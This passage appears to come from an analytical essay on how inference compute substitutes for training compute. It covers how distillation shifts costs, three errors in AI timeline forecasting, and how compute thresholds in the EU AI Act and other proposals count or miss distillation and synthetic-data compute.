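For language models, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, estimates that ten times as much inference can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. His earlier essay for Forethought turns this into a rule of thumb:

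effective OOMs = OOMs of pre-training + 0.7 × OOMs of inference

The most recent estimate is from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), which groups published benchmark results by training compute and tokens used. Models in the higher-compute group needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while those with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 OOMs, which would match Ord's rule, but these token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 OOMs.

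The table puts all these estimates in the same form. For Villalobos and Atkinson, it gives the average rate over the whole range of each technique.

| Estimate | Extra inference to replace a tenfold cut in training | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 15-fold | Stops when almost no search is left |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, tree search | 10-fold | Replaces up to 1.6 OOMs of training, and nothing near perfect play |
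| Villalobos and Atkinson, many attempts with cheap checking | 100-fold | Replaces up to 3 OOMs of training |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, many attempts with costly checking | 28-fold | Replaces up to 1 OOM of training |
| Ord's rule | 27-fold (range 10 to 100) | Often levels off after a few OOMs of inference |
| Ruiloba Portilla, science questions | 14-fold, in tokens | One score on one test |

These rates are surprisingly similar for such different tasks, but they aren't fixed. Villalobos and Atkinson expect combinations of techniques to save only 2 to 3 OOMs in most cases, because many of the techniques exploit the same weakness. The rate also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times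 as much from additional tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of using tools in conversation, the smaller one gained more.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute. If developers follow the usual guideline and increase a model's size with the square root of its training compute, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third as many parameters. Generating 14 times as many tokens with the smaller model would then take less than five times as much compute, much less than the table suggests.

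None of these rates measures the compute needed to convert a reasoning model into a cheaper one. A developer who wanted to cut inference compute tenfold by pre-training a better model might need around five to ten times as much training compute, but fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32B student took less than a thousandth of the compute used to pre-train the teacher. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that some other improvements made after pre-training gave gains equivalent to using 5 to 20 times as much training compute, at less than 1% of the training cost. A forecast that applies the ordinary exchange rate to distillation will therefore greatly overestimate the compute it requires.

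### The cost of a model over its lifetime

Ord adds up the compute for a model's whole life like this:

C ≈ ND + C_post-training + dNI

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of answers the model gives, and I the number of tokens per answer. With the usual factors of six for training and two for inference, it becomes

C ≈ 6ND + C_post-training + 2dNI

Ord's rough figures for a model of GPT-4's class are 10¹² parameters, 10¹³ training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. With these figures, deployment compute overtakes pre-training compute after the ten billion answers mentioned earlier, or after 30 billion if the factors of six and two are included.

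The formula shows why the number of answers matters so much. Suppose a developer can improve a model by scaling up either pre-training or inference tenfold. If the model will answer a single question, the extra inference takes very little compute compared with training. If deployment already accounts for nearly all the compute, ten times as much inference would raise the total nearly tenfold, but ten times as much pre-training would raise it only about threefold, because the model would have about three times as many parameters.

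Epoch AI used the exchange rate between training and inference to calculate the split that minimizes total compute. If one OOM of training replaces s OOMs of inference, the developer should use a share s / (1 + s) of all compute for training. Equal exchange gives an even split, and Ord's rule gives 59% to training. The calculation assumes that the developer can still exchange one for the other and knows how much people will use the model. If the developer has already used all the known ways of saving inference, deployment can take a much larger share. Ord writes that commercial frontier systems usually do use more compute for deployment than for training.

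Distillation affects two terms in Ord's formula. The compute used to generate the teacher's text and train the student counts toward the post-training term, and the student lowers N, I or both in the deployment term. Because the deployment term also contains d, extensive distillation can be worthwhile for a popular model.

### A capability that first needs 100 times the inference

Suppose a model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and normally uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer. It can solve a new kind of problem, but only about once in 100 attempts. A program can recognise the correct solution, so each solved problem takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The developer collects solutions to 10 million such problems, which takes 10²⁴ FLOP, and trains a copy of the model on them. If a solution is 5,000 tokens long and the model has 100 billion active parameters, the training takes another 3 × 10²² FLOP. The whole project uses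 about 1% as much compute as the original training.

The result depends on retention, the share of those two OOMs of extra inference that the copy no longer needs. At full retention, the copy solves the problem on its first attempt, and at half retention it needs ten attempts. The last column shows how long customers wait until solving a problem costs as much as an ordinary answer does today, assuming that distillation takes three months and that better chips and software cut all running costs threefold each year.

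| Retention | FLOP per solved problem | Total for a billion problems, with distillation | Break-even volume | Wait for the ordinary price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10¹⁷ | 1.01 × 10²⁶ | never | 4.2 years |
| Half | 10¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11 million problems | 2.1 years |
| Full | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 10 million problems | 3 months |

About 10²⁴ FLOP moves from the runtime budget to the training budget. At full retention, the runtime compute for the billion problems falls by 99%. The capability first exists on the same date in all three rows, and only the date when it becomes affordable to use changes. A customer willing to pay ten times the ordinary price would wait three months at half retention and 2.1 years with no retention.

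A forecast based only on pre-training would place the first demonstration two years too late and, at full retention, affordable use 21 months too late. By Ord's rule, using 100 times as much inference compute is equivalent to using about 25 times as much pre-training compute (1.4 OOMs). If training compute grew fivefold a year, as Epoch estimated for 2020 to 2024, a developer would need two years to train a model that solved these problems on the first attempt.

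Continued pre-training also limits how long customers have to wait when distillation fails. The larger model would have about five times as many parameters, but threefold savings each year for two years would more than offset that. The 4.2-year wait in the first row would therefore shrink to about two years, unless pre-training slows down. Ord thinks it already has, but it is unclear by how much.

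### Three accounting errors

Someone forecasting when a capability will first appear has to count the compute used to train the teacher as well as the student, because the student could not have existed without the teacher. Making DeepSeek's 7B student took roughly 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, including the generation of its training text, while pre-training R1's base model took nearly 4,000 times as much. The student's figure is enough for a company that already has R1 and a base model for the student. A forecaster who treated it as the full requirement would conclude that many more organisations could have been the first to reach the capability.

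Forecasters can also count distillation twice. Suppose a student matches its teacher and costs a tenth as much to run. The owner can run ten times as many copies for the same money, so output rises tenfold. If a forecaster also records the student as a tenfold gain in software efficiency, Epoch's formula with c = 1 gives a hundredfold increase. Price forecasts can contain the same error. If the cost of a fixed capability falls tenfold a year and distillation already accounts for a factor of three, adding distillation separately raises the forecast decline to thirtyfold a year, which makes the forecast price nine times too low after two years.

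Using a single efficiency figure for training and inference makes this error harder to notice. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, assumes that training and inference efficiency improve at the same rate. This helps to keep the model to eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. But distillation makes an existing capability cheaper to run without making the next frontier model cheaper to train by the same factor. Anyone who estimates efficiency from falling running costs and applies it to frontier training is assuming help from a teacher model that doesn't exist yet. A lab can create such a teacher by amplifying its best model, but then the forecast should include the compute used for amplification.

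Synthetic training data raises the same problem. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, expects that modelling data properly would lengthen timelines a little, at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data. Generating good synthetic data also takes inference compute, which can be the largest part of the cost when correct answers are rare.

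The third error is to treat the cost of running a system as fixed. Ord points out that if a new model needs 100 times as much inference, the chips that trained it can run only 1% as many copies. A lab that could have run a million AI researchers at the ordinary cost could run only 10,000. Distillation with half retention would raise that to 100,000, and with full retention to a million. A timeline model in which AI speeds up AI research will therefore predict progress that is too slow after distillation if it fixes the cost high, and too fast before distillation if it fixes the cost low. The August 2026 update to the AI Futures Project's model partly accounts for delays by simulating the leading AI's training run, so better software has an effect only after training. This change made the fastest takeoffs less likely. Timeline models need a similar allowance for the time distillation takes.

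### The same problem in law

Lawmakers who use training compute to identify risky models have to decide which compute to count. The EU AI Act applies additional rules to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, as did a US executive order that is no longer in force.

Substituting inference compute for training compute allows a model below the threshold to perform like one above it. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference. By his rule, the extra inference is equivalent to 2.8 OOMs of training compute, so the model performs almost as if it had been trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the data slightly weaken this worry, because the benefit of extra tokens levelled off in every period studied and models with more training generally scored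 higher at any given number of tokens. He still warns against discounting the effect on capabilities. Even a smaller gain could matter to someone who needs only a few dangerous answers and can pay for a lot of inference on each. Ord notes that the code of practice for the EU Act requires developers to take inference compute into account when they assess a model.

The EU AI Act counts at least some of the teacher's work as training compute. Recital 111, which covers how to interpret the Act's compute threshold, includes synthetic data generation in a model's cumulative training compute, along with pre-training and fine-tuning. Ord likewise writes that inference during training counts. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model and 2 × 10²⁴ to generate its training text, the total would be above the threshold, although the training alone would not. The duty to comply begins only when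 the developer places the model on the EU market, so a lab could use a much more capable model internally first. The recital leaves unclear how to count text generated by another company's model, and whether the total includes any of the teacher's own training.

Counting the teacher's inference would rarely put a small student over a compute threshold. R1's pre-training compute was about a third of the EU threshold, and fine-tuning all six students took only about 10²² FLOP in total. A compute threshold works best on the first system with a capability, since that system usually takes the most compute to make.

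A stricter proposal has the same gap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP, and monitoring runs above 10²² FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3-Base would have exceeded the 10²⁴ limit. But fine-tuning the 32B student took only about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so once the teacher and a base model existed, anyone could have done it without reaching even the monitoring threshold.

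In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project proposes requirements on how much compute labs allocate to developing frontier models, and expects labs to use some of the rest to serve existing models to customers. However, developers can keep the answers they give customers and use them as training data, so rules on how companies divide their compute would need to cover what happens to those answers.

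### Whether the runtime constraint lasts

Some people expect runtime cost to hold back advanced AI only briefly, because developers will distil each expensive capability into a cheap model. Others expect every new frontier to need heavy inference again, so the best AI available will always be expensive to run. These views differ on several quantities that a timeline model could include:

| Parameter | Makes the constraint short | Makes it last |
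|---|---|---|
| Retention | Nearly all of the gain | Half or less |
| Time to make the distilled version | A few months | As long as the gap between frontier models |
| Extra inference at each new frontier | Shrinks over time | Stays at 100-fold or grows |
| Ease of checking answers | A program can do it | Experts disagree or take weeks |
| Number of uses | Billions | A few thousand |

If each round of amplification adds the same amount, the number of cycles before a capability becomes cheap is inversely proportional to retention. Suppose again that amplification adds two OOMs of inference. At half retention, the first distilled model gains the equivalent of one OOM at ordinary cost. The developer then amplifies that model by two OOMs and distils half of the gain, so the second distilled model matches the first amplified model at ordinary cost. At a quarter retention, this takes four cycles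 instead of two. If the gains shrink from one cycle to the next, it takes longer and might never happen.

The evidence for high retention is mixed. The LMSYS student cut its reasoning by two thirds and became more accurate. But CRISP lowered its model's score by nearly 12 points on the AIME, a test closer to the limit of the model's ability, and AlphaGo Zero's network remained far weaker without search than with it. The extra inference used by frontier models also shows little sign of shrinking. Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens at which models reached their best scores had generally grown over time. In October 2025, Ord noted that no lab was yet known to have used repeated amplification and distillation successfully on language models, and he took this as a reason for caution about how far the method will go.

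Runtime cost is more likely to be a short-lived constraint for a fixed, checkable capability, since a developer can keep distilling until the task is cheap to run. A lab that always wants to use its newest and strongest model for research may face high running costs indefinitely. A timeline model can represent both cases by giving each capability a runtime cost that starts high and falls after a delay, instead of using one permanent figure for AI as a whole.

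The length of that delay matters more now that the forecast dates are so close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. If the first system with the necessary skill needed 100 times the usual inference, a company might not be able to run enough copies to prefer AI researchers. Waiting three months for distillation would still fit within 2027, but a two-year delay would push the milestone past that year.

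Running costs have not stopped AI from speeding up research so far. The same forecast cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. A lab can also justify paying far more for a research result than a customer would pay for an ordinary answer, so AI could transform research inside the leading companies well before the same ability is cheap enough for everyone else.
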